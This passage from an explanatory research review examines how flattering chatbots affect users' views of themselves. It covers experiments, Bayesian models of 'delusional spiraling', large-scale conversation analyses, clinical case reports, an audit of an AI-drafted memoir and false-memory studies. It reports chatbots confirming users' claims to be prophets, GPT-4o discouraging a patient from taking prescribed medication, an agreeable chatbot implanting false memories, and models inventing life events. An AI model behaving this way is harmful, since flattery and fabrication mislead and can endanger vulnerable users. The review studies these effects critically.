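Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Cheng and colleagues' participants had preferred approving replies, and when Ibrahim and colleagues offered 500 people a choice of three chatbots, 54.6% chose the affirming one. But those people were choosing between affirmation and neutrality or criticism, not between a normal amount of flattery and more. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks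 to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

### Do users notice?

Users often notice flattery, but they rarely write about its effect on how people see themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They searched for words related to sycophancy, so the sample favoured people with something to say about it. About 0.26% of the 54,014 users in the data, or roughly 140 people, expressed concern about inflated self-importance or a distorted view of oneself.

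The figure is an estimate based on word lists and doesn't measure how many people noticed the problem in themselves. The user Noshin and colleagues quote on this point complains that ChatGPT convinced other people they were geniuses. Someone who has come to think too highly of themselves probably won't report it, because they believe their new opinion is correct.

Users described several ways they catch a chatbot flattering them. Some watch for stock phrases such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". One, who used ChatGPT to plan a startup, deliberately proposed bad ideas and found that it supported those too. Others put the same question to several chatbots or pretended to be someone else. Many found the compliments irritating rather than harmful, but some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted them.

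People seem to find flattery harder to notice while they are working on something else. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority couldn't tell their styles apart. Many participants could, however, describe chatbots they had used in daily life that agreed with everything.

There is very little evidence on how long any effect on self-concept lasts. Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of brief conversations, and Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after a single exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they used the chatbot throughout and answered the final survey when the trial ended. To find out whether a change persists, researchers would need to ask the same questions again some weeks after the flattery stops.

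## Can repeated flattery lead to delusions about oneself?

In theory, repeated praise from a chatbot can convince even a careful reasoner that they are exceptional, if they underestimate how freely the chatbot gives it. In well-documented cases, chatbots have also agreed with users' grandiose beliefs. But chat logs and case reports can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusion or agreed with one that was already forming.

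A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when the person meets evidence against it. A grandiose delusion is about the person's own importance, for example that they are a prophet or have a secret mission. This goes far beyond a high opinion of oneself, so we can learn little about grandiose delusions from the experiments in which people rated themselves a little further above average after a flattering chat.

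### How praise adds up

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It multiplies the odds that the belief is true by the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the belief is false.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that they have a rare talent for composing, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. They show a chatbot a piece of their music, and it praises them. If the chatbot praises 95% of talented users and 90% of everyone else, the praise multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of talent. But if the user thinks the chatbot praises only 30% of untalented people, they will multiply the odds by 95/30, or about 3.17. The table shows the results of three rounds of praise. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

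| Rounds of praise | User knows it praises 90% of the untalented | User thinks it praises 30% of the untalented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | odds 0.25, belief 20% | odds 0.25, belief 20% |
| 1 | odds 0.26, belief 21% | odds 0.79, belief 44% |
| 2 | odds 0.28, belief 22% | odds 2.51, belief 71% |
| 3 | odds 0.29, belief 23% | odds 7.94, belief 89% |

The second user makes two mistakes. They underestimate how often untalented people receive praise, which raises their belief that they are talented from 20% to 44%. They also treat each round of praise as new evidence, which raises it to 89%. A friend who praises the same song three times has given only one independent review. If the second and third rounds of praise merely repeat the first, the belief should stop at 44%.

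A lukewarm reply from this chatbot would be more informative than praise. Untalented users get one 10% of the time and talented users 5% of the time, so it should halve the odds and lower the belief to 11%.

### Two formal accounts

In the example, the chatbot praises people whatever they say. Two mathematical accounts from 2026 deal instead with a chatbot that adjusts its evidence to the user's opinion.

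In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths imagine a user who states a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would give examples from the world as it is. A user who doesn't realise this and keeps stating the same hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it without getting closer to the truth.

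Averaged over many users, belief doesn't change. Suppose 100 people each give themselves a 20% chance of having a rare talent. At first, about 20 tell the chatbot that they have it and about 80 that they don't, and the chatbot agrees with all of them. In the long run, about 20 people become convinced that they are talented and about 80 that they aren't. If 20 of them really were talented, honest evidence could produce the same split, but the people it convinced of their talent would be the ones who had it.

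This result requires the user to believe, wrongly, that the chatbot's examples don't depend on what the user said. The user otherwise reasons correctly, so the result doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. People typically guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

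| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time.)

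The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, but it raised their confidence by only about five points. Most of the gap between the groups arose because people who saw random sequences lost confidence in guesses that were usually wrong, so the chatbot mainly kept people from having doubts they should have had. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which may have distorted the comparison. Few people care whether they are right about a number sequence, so the experiment can't show how people would treat evidence about their own talents.

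Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations instead of people. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of some claim and talks to a bot for 100 rounds. In each round:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to their belief. A user who is 70% sure of the claim voices it 70% of the time.
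2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial bot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user revises their belief with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Each supportive answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a user needs 12 more supporting answers than opposing ones to go from 50% to 99% confidence in a belief. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became 99% sure of something false. This hardly ever happened in 10,000 simulated conversations with an impartial bot, but it happened about half the time when every answer was sycophantic. Even a bot that was sycophantic in one answer out of ten caused significantly more spirals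 than an impartial one.

The researchers then changed the assumptions. A bot that could only report true evidence caused fewer spirals, but it still caused some by choosing which truths to mention. A user who suspected sycophancy but didn't know how much there was also spiraled less often. A moderately sycophantic bot could still mislead this user, but the user saw through an extremely sycophantic one more quickly.

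The word "ideal" in the paper's title needs some qualification. The first user calculates perfectly but is wrong about the bot, which is the same kind of mistake as thinking that a chatbot rarely praises the untalented. The suspicious user understands the bot's strategy, so big errors must be rare. By Bayes' rule, a suspicious user who starts at 50% will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they think possible. Chandra and colleagues fairly answer that even a very small increase in risk matters when a product has a billion users.

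A bigger problem with applying the model to beliefs about oneself is that its simulated bot supports modest statements as readily as boastful ones. In the model, a user who starts out seeing a 20% chance that they are talented, and talks to a bot that is always sycophantic, becomes wrongly convinced of their talent only about 1% of the time, because they mostly say they are ordinary and the bot agrees. Real chatbots often contradict modesty, for example by reassuring people who admit behaving badly. Always praising users, as in the composing example, could be more dangerous than agreeing with whatever they say.

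Neither account explains why a belief would become fixed. If the user who is 89% sure of their talent learned that the chatbot praises nearly everyone, they would go back to 23%. Someone with a delusion would not, so these calculations cannot fully explain delusions. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesise that sycophancy may combine with chatbots' tendency to mirror a user's way of speaking and their ability to produce endless personalised content.

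### How often do chatbots endorse grandiose beliefs?

The largest analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. To protect privacy, they had language models rate the conversations and write summaries of groups of similar ones.

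One of their measures was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. They called it severe if the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs or provided fabricated information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

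Neither figure is a rate of grandiose delusions, because both also cover beliefs about such things as conspiracies. The most common subject was what other people were thinking, but beliefs about the user's own identity and abilities also came up often. In one group of severe cases, users said they were prophets, divine beings or chosen ones. Claude responded with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and the users built further claims on each answer. Across all subjects, Claude more often validated users' existing beliefs than invented something new, and the potential for distortion usually grew during the conversation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received positive ratings more often than average.

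The figures count conversations, and someone in a spiral may have hundreds of them, so the share of users affected could be much smaller than 0.076%. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately and would have missed anyone whose beliefs changed gradually over many chats or who acted on them without telling Claude. Their automatic ratings were usually within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is good enough for a rough estimate but not for a precise count of severe cases. Other chatbots may behave differently.

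*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people whose messages showed signs of delusions and who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. A language model searched the messages for 28 kinds of statement, and its decisions matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

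In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or to the content of the chat. For example, it told one user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Because the figure includes praise for ideas, the share of messages that called users themselves special is lower. In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or soon would. One user called themselves "the literal god of realness", and another tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

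The 37.5% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so we don't know how often chatbots give such grand praise to people who use them just as heavily and stay well. If that rate is also around a third of messages, the praise alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. Messages that attributed grand significance tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, but a user who was already excited about a discovery would both prompt such messages and keep talking.

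At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which was known for flattery. There was too little data to compare it with GPT-5, which also produced sycophantic messages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how the two models respond to delusional users. Its reviewers described one GPT-4o conversation as full of reinforcement with nothing to protect the user. In another conversation, GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often opened with a sentence that seemed to validate them.

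### Clinical cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept for about five hours in six nights and talked intensively to GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed", and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed.

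The chatbot gave some good advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it played down the possibility of mania even after he had gone to hospital. He later said he had become attached to it and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The transcript is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, since he cited its advice when he first refused the medication.

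*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. The chats clearly came before the crisis, but she also had a mild fever, a fast heartbeat, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

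In another case, the belief came first. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who thought coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment when he started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that they found notes on 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions worsened, though these were not necessarily delusions about themselves. These numbers don't give a reliable rate of harm, because the search could only find patients whose clinicians had written about chatbots.

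### Cause or selection?

All this evidence fits at least two explanations. One is that flattery turns an ordinary hope into a delusion. The other is selection. People who are becoming unwell may seek out long conversations about their special role, and a chatbot is available at night when their friends are asleep. Mania can make people talkative, sleepless and full of grand ideas, so it could cause both the delusion and the long conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

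Both explanations could also be true of the same person. Someone might start talking to a chatbot because they are becoming manic, then stay ill for longer because it agrees with them.

The order of events gives a little evidence about whether flattery led to a delusion. Psychiatrists hope to learn more from patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A dated log can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a special mission, but it may not show that the user had stopped sleeping a week earlier.

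A randomised trial could help show whether flattery causes delusions or whether people who are already becoming unwell are more likely to use flattering chatbots. A company would randomly give some users its normal chatbot and others a less flattering version, then follow both groups for several months. Clinicians who didn't know which version each person had would assess the users at the start and the end. People who were already becoming unwell would be about equally common in both groups, so their presence couldn't explain a higher rate of new grandiose delusions among users of the normal version. Reducing flattery is also easier to justify ethically than adding it.

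A trial testing whether flattery leads to delusions would have to be very large. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If less flattery halved that rate, researchers would need about 67,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single week's figures. The three-week trial that found no clear effect of affirmation on self-ratings provides almost no evidence about rare delusions, because we would expect only about one of its 1,364 participants to show signs of psychosis or mania in any week.

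A smaller trial could test whether chatbots prolong delusions in people who already have them. The man in Shah and Morrin's report improved on a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he was also off drugs, sleeping again and receiving treatment. Doctors could randomly assign similar patients to standard care with or without this restriction and compare how long their delusions last.

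## What happens when AI writes a person's life story?

An AI-written life story may stay close to what the person told the system or consist mostly of scenes nobody can confirm, depending largely on how much real material the model has for each page. It is unclear whether people come to believe the invented parts. In experiments, chatbots and AI-altered pictures have given people false memories, but only of things like a filmed robbery or photographs the researchers supplied.

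### Why it matters who tells the story

McAdams, who developed the Life Story Interview, argues that people form an identity partly by turning selected events into a story and revising it as they go. Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, use the term "autobiographical reasoning" for connecting past experiences with how one sees oneself now. They note that some features of life stories, such as coherence, correlate with well-being. This correlation doesn't prove that telling a coherent story makes people happier, because happier people may find it easier to tell one.

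In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) mentions leaving a secure job in law for philosophy as part of her own story. A model writing about such a move might present it as a brave decision or as part of a habit of giving things up. The person could disagree, but they would start from a finished interpretation and might never consider another. The same problem arises with human ghostwriters, but few people hire one.

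### From interview to finished chapter

*StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes an autobiography system designed to leave the user in control. The system divides the work among five AI agents, each a language model with its own job.

First, one agent interviews the user to gather memories while another takes notes, splits the answers into separate memories and suggests follow-up questions. Users can skip questions and choose topics for the next session, and the interviewer treats a short or unenthusiastic answer as a sign to change the subject.

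Other products could skip the interview and write from an archive, such as ChatGPT's stored memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that most of these memories were grounded in what users had typed. But an archive can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Osler gives the example of a phone that turns years of family Christmas photos into a short video with sentimental music. The video suggests a loving family, perhaps because the software left out the angry faces or because nobody took photos during the arguments.

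Next, StorySage's planning agent selects material by grouping related memories, deciding where each group belongs in the book and checking that it has left nothing out. Talaei and colleagues tested this in simulations where a language model played four real people, using their Wikipedia biographies. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the finished text covered 96% of the memories in the system's notes, compared with 62% for a simpler system they built as a baseline.

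A good life story needs selection as well as coverage. Some people who tried StorySage found its text repetitive, and one person who used the simpler system was glad that it hadn't included every aside and joke. A human biographer would leave out a good deal, and choosing what to omit is a large part of what makes a life story an interpretation. StorySage mostly leaves this choice to the user, who decides what to talk about.

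A writing agent then drafts the text from the user's own words. In the simulations, a model checked the claims in the GPT-4o version and judged that about 99% were supported by what the simulated person had said. Real users also found the facts largely right, but some noticed adjectives and emotions they had never expressed. The system tended to write in a positive tone even when the user had described a memory differently. Talaei and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's training on human preferences, a kind of training that also rewards flattery.

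A user might say, "We moved to Leeds when I was nine and I didn't know anyone," and the AI's draft might read, "At nine, I embraced the adventure of a new city." The age and place are correct, but the draft has turned a lonely child into an adventurous one, a change that a fact-checker who looked only at names and dates would miss.

StorySage gives users a chance to catch this by showing them the latest draft after each session. They can edit it directly or ask the system to change it. Talaei and colleagues compared the first impressions of 14 people who used StorySage with those of 14 who used the simpler system, which had no editing feature. Each person did two 15-minute interviews. On a seven-point scale, StorySage's median rating for how well users could guide the interview was two points higher. Its users also found their autobiographies more complete, but not significantly more accurate.

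The questionnaire covered control, conversation, satisfaction and speed, but not whether people saw themselves differently after reading about their lives. One participant said the system "wrote a better biography for me than I could do myself". This is high praise for the software, but it might worry anyone who thinks the benefit comes from working out the story yourself.

Editing also makes it harder to remember who wrote what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people produced ideas and short texts, some with AI and some without, and often misremembered which were which when asked later. The texts were about general problems such as climate change, and people may keep better track of sentences about their own childhood. But a user who leaves in "embraced the adventure" could plausibly come to think of the phrase as their own.

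### A memoir with 366 memories

Heather Renze, a professional author and early employee of the note-taking company Evernote, used ChatGPT to draft a gift book about her life. The book had one first-person entry for each day of a leap year, each drawing a lesson from a single memory. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports what happened when she had those memories checked before publication.

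According to the surviving logs, the models received a template, two sample entries containing some facts about her, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. It is unclear from the logs what else came up in the chats or what the models already knew about her from their training. An AI auditor later compared the main scene in every entry with her two memoirs, her published writing and talks, and several smaller sources, and gave each scene one of four verdicts.

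| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support this particular scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or places in an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 entries, 354 (96.7%) failed the check. Most of the 12 that passed covered well-known parts of her career, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years.

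Some inventions recurred. The auditor's notes on several entries mention children Renze doesn't have, a keynote speech in Antarctica and a serious car accident in adulthood. Renze did survive a car accident, but as a teenager. Other entries described her as an ocean sailor, but the records confirm only that she once lived on a sailboat in Mexico. Errors like these last two may be harder to spot than random ones because they resemble something that happened.

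The high failure rate is not very surprising, because the book needed 366 memories and the models had two sample entries. A human ghostwriter who had never met Renze would also have had to make things up. A fairer test would supply the records, and Renze tried this with newer models on a random sample of 60 days.

| Model | What it received | Verified scenes, out of 60 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
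| GPT-5.4 | Template, sample entries and quotation | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Template, sample entries and quotation | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | The same, plus excerpts from her records | 10 | 83.3% |

Grounding therefore helped, but five out of six scenes still failed. The improvement may not come from the records alone, because the grounded model was also instructed to use only supported material and to say when it lacked information. The 83.3% failure rate could overstate how often a model with full access to the records would fail. The software picked excerpts to match each day's quotation, so the model may have had nothing suitable on many days. The AI raters were also given only excerpts, and could have failed a scene that her memoirs support elsewhere.

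StorySage's 99% score and Renze's 83.3% failure rate measure different things, so they don't conflict. StorySage writes up memories the user has just described, and the check compares each claim with the conversation. If a user misremembers an event, StorySage scores well for repeating the mistake. Renze's models had to find or invent a scene that suited a quotation, and the check compared the whole scene with documents about her life.

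Renze's audit covers only one life, her own. She ruled on just four disputed points herself and left the other verdicts to the AI auditor, which wrongly treated some claims about her education as false until she confirmed them. A language model also drafted the paper, and an outside reviewer caught an error in an early version, which said that people had assigned all the verdicts.

To check the auditor, Renze had two more AI raters each judge 60 entries again. The first agreed with the auditor on whether a scene was verified in 95% of cases, and the second in 98%. These figures are weaker evidence of the auditor's reliability than they seem. The second rater failed all 60 of its entries, and the auditor had passed only one of them, so they agreed on the other 59. Agreement on the exact verdict was lower, at 63% and 82%.

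Most of the disagreement involved the "weak" category. In one entry, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote, and the records confirm the job but not the hours. The auditor called the scene unverified, while the other two raters called it weak. The count of 227 entries with real people or places in invented scenes is therefore much less certain than the finding that very few scenes had support.

A failed check also doesn't mean that a scene is false. Only the 19 contradicted entries contain claims that the records disprove, and few people record every late night at the office. But a model with no information about a private evening could describe it correctly only by luck. Most of the unconfirmed scenes are probably inventions, unless the chats contained far more about Renze's life than the logs show.

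### Do people come to believe invented memories?

Renze could reject the invented children at once. A scene in which she works late at a real company with a real colleague is harder to reject, because she may have had many such evenings and forgotten most of them. Someone reading a draft of their own memoir might easily assume that such a scene happened.

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people can acquire false memories of their own lives. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers suggested to people that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children, and 25% came to report a memory of it. In a larger replication, 35% did. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) also cites an analysis of eight experiments with 423 people, in which about 30% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted to some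 degree that the event had happened. The false memory rate rose to 46% when researchers included information about the person in the suggestion, asked them to imagine the event, and didn't show them a photo of it.

Like the older experiments, an AI-written memoir uses personal details and invites the reader to picture a scene. But the researchers in those experiments also built trust and guided people through the process, often over several interviews, so reading a draft once may have much less effect.

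Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can create false memories of a filmed crime, rather than of the participants' own lives. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading, before taking a memory test. One misleading question was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered the questions in a written survey, another with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third with a chatbot that responded to each answer. The researchers had instructed the responsive chatbot to agree with people, so if someone answered yes to the camera question, it confirmed the answer, added invented details and praised their attention. A control group took the memory test without answering the 25 questions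 first.

The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The agreeable chatbot's users had more than three times as many false memories as the control group at first, but less than twice as many a week later. Their own errors hadn't faded. The control group had started making more of them, presumably as people forgot the video and guessed. The chatbot's users also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group. (Some summaries say that the chatbot misled 36.4% of its users. The figure is 1.82 divided by five, so it is a share of the misleading details, not of the people.)

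The fixed script and the agreeable chatbot asked the same questions, so the difference in their effects comes from the chatbot's agreement and added detail. A memoir-writing chatbot could have a similar effect if a user hesitantly confirmed a scene and the chatbot replied with a fuller version. However, the participants had watched two minutes of blurry footage of strangers, so they had far less to check the chatbot against than most people have for the important events of their own lives.

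In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), a follow-up experiment with 180 people, chatbots inserted small pieces of false information into a conversation, which also increased false memories. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the material was an article with no personal relevance to the participants, and they took the memory test immediately.

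Altered pictures can have the same effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images of daily life, news and documentary subjects. After an unrelated task, a quarter of the participants saw the originals again and the others saw versions that AI had edited, animated or both. The AI might, for example, add soldiers to a scene. People who saw videos made from edited images reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. Seeing the originals twice may have improved that group's memory, which would make the videos' effect look larger than it was.

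None of these pictures came from the participants' own albums, where they might notice a change more easily or care about it more. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a paper on AI photo editing as a way of remembering, asks whether you would still remember a friend who had vanished from every photo you had together, a question that experiments with strangers' photos can't answer.

A life story that invents nothing can also change how someone remembers their past. *Past Imperfect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes 2019 research in which Lawrence Patihis and colleagues asked 500 people to write about childhood memories of their mothers. Those who wrote about times when their mother had failed to show warmth later recalled feeling less love for her in childhood, and felt less love for her at the time of the study, than those who wrote about happier moments.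 The effects lasted about four weeks on average and had begun to fade by eight.

This research did not involve AI, and participants wrote the memories themselves. Unlike the chatbot and picture experiments, though, it concerned participants' own lives, and it suggests that the choice of questions matters. An AI interviewer that asks mainly about warm family moments might leave the user with a warmer view of their parents for a few weeks, even if it records every answer accurately.

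### Who gets to interpret a life?

Philosophers disagree about whether AI-written self-descriptions threaten a person's role in interpreting their own life. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) cite two critics who see such a threat. Eran Fisher argues that algorithms try to bypass people's reflection and end up weakening it. Sibichan Joseph warns of a "collapse of introspection" as people hand over the work of understanding themselves.

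Osler is less sweeping and describes several risks. One is "narrative gaslighting", the philosopher Regina Fabry's term for undermining someone's confidence that they can give a reliable account of their own life. Fabry had people in mind, such as a partner who keeps insisting that an argument never happened. Osler extends the idea to phones. Someone who has left an abusive relationship may have hundreds of smiling photos from it, and when an app arranges these into a story of love and care, they may begin to doubt their own memory of the abuse.

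Unlike a manipulative partner, the phone doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but the harm to the person's confidence could be similar. The case is imagined, and Osler offers no evidence of how often it happens. She also discusses the opposite possibility, that a mood record could remind someone with depression that earlier episodes passed.

Another risk is that people may defer to a chatbot's interpretation because they think it is impartial and has read a great deal, while also talking to it as they would to a friend. If it tells someone they were brave to raise a problem at work, they may adopt a view of the event they wouldn't have reached themselves.

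Osler also worries that people may have too much control over the story. Friends and relatives check each other's stories. Her sister would accept that Osler is bossy but would doubt her if she claimed to be quiet. A chatbot has only the user's account and tends to agree with it, so a cruel person could get it to confirm that they are self-sacrificing. She cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 and believed he was a trained assassin. His chatbot companion said it believed in his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis, so his case is extreme.

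Deference and excessive control can occur together. A user who describes a divorce entirely from their own side has already shaped the chatbot's answer. If they then treat its sympathetic summary as an independent opinion, they are deferring to a version of their own account.

Longo and Kudina reply that the critics imagine users as too passive. In their view, people react to a model's description of them, notice where it fits badly, correct it and often show it to others, and their understanding of themselves develops through this process. One blogger they cite decided that ChatGPT's flattering portrait "sounded like me without being about me". A journalist who asked for an image of his life had to tell the system that he was a writer, not a photographer. Reddit users compared what ChatGPT had written about them, and one joked that the description fitted "basically everyone on Reddit".

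The Reddit joke illustrates how sharing can help. Users who compare their descriptions roughly repeat the test in which people read a stranger's profile as well as their own, and they can discover that the praise is generic. This supports Longo and Kudina's claim that other people play a part in even the chats that seem most private.

Their evidence is biased, though, because it comes from blogs, a Reddit thread and published reflections by people who chose to write about the experience. It leaves out anyone who read their portrait, believed it and never wrote about it. The examples show that people can contest what a model writes about them, but not how many do.

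Most of the examples are also short descriptions of character or facts that the user can easily check, such as the journalist's job. Public discussion is far less useful for an invented memory of a conversation with a parent who has since died, because no other Reddit user would have been present. The person most at risk in Osler's example would also struggle to object, since they have lost confidence in the memories they would need to correct the story. Longo and Kudina's reply is therefore strongest for general claims about personality and weakest for private events that the person only half remembers.

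### Asking ChatGPT whether a life makes sense

Kvietkute and Ness interviewed 16 people in Norway, aged 20 to 25, who regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or emotional matters. They recruited participants through posters on a university campus, so the group was young, educated and used to the technology. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

One participant had pasted a 5,000-word autobiography into ChatGPT and asked whether their "patterns made sense". Others asked why they always fell for unavailable partners, or whether something in their childhood explained how they reacted now. These people told their own stories but asked a model to help interpret them, and McAdams and the critics of AI consider interpretation the important part.

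Participants read the results critically. One found the exercise fascinating but said that ChatGPT "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". Another said that some of its connections were a stretch but had still made them think. Many seemed to value its answers as prompts for reflection even when they doubted them, which is close to what Longo and Kudina describe.

Some of the findings also supported the critics. Several participants used ChatGPT "instead of asking a friend", at least for small matters, so no friend had the chance to disagree with their version of events. Many asked it to set out the arguments and then made up their own minds, but one admitted, "Sometimes I just do what it says—it's easier than thinking through everything myself." That remark was about decisions, not life stories. People who let ChatGPT interpret their past in the same way may find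 it harder to notice, because there is no clear moment when they choose to accept its version.

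## What do stories starring the reader do to children?

Young children seem to enjoy books about themselves, and they may learn new words from them more easily. Researchers know little about whether these books change what children believe about themselves. They have measured smiles, speech, vocabulary, liking and self-control rather than self-concept, and none of the experiments on personalised stories described below followed children for months. Research on praise comes closer to answering this question, because these stories usually praise their hero and one study of praise followed children's self-esteem over time.

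### Storybooks to order

In 2025 Google added a tool called Storybook to its chatbot, Gemini. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), a user describes the story and art style they want, or supplies their own pictures, and within seconds gets a ten-page illustrated book in any of 45 languages. Google suggested using it to explain the solar system, teach kindness or turn family memories into a book. In Google's example, a mother uploads her résumé so her daughters can read a story about what she does at work.

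Smaller companies sell books with the customer's child in them. Landymore (2026), in *AI-Generated Children's Stories Contain Bizarre Patterns*, names Imagitime, StoryWonderBook and Childbook.ai. With the simplest of these generators, parents upload photos and receive a finished story, and personalisation is central to the appeal, according to Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?*

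Personalised books are older than generative AI. The publisher Wonderbly sells a story about a child who has lost their name and finds its letters one by one. But a human author wrote that plot, and every buyer gets some version of it. An AI system can write a new plot for each child, so what the parent types in can affect anything in the story. The adult who reads it aloud at bedtime may be the first adult to see it.

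In 2026 these books caused arguments within families. Myle's *'Grandmaslop'* describes grandparents who use Gemini and ChatGPT to make storybooks about their grandchildren, and parents who object over privacy, consent and authenticity. Single pictures also cause unease. The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) describes a mother who received cheerful AI images of her toddlers riding the Polar Express, with their faces subtly altered. The psychologist Martin Seligman, one of the researchers who had GPT-4 write narratives from people's passing thoughts, sides with the grandparents and has Claude write adventures starring his grandsons. AARP's *How Using Artificial Intelligence Brought Me Closer to My Grandchildren* compares the technology to the video calls that let grandparents read bedtime stories from far away.

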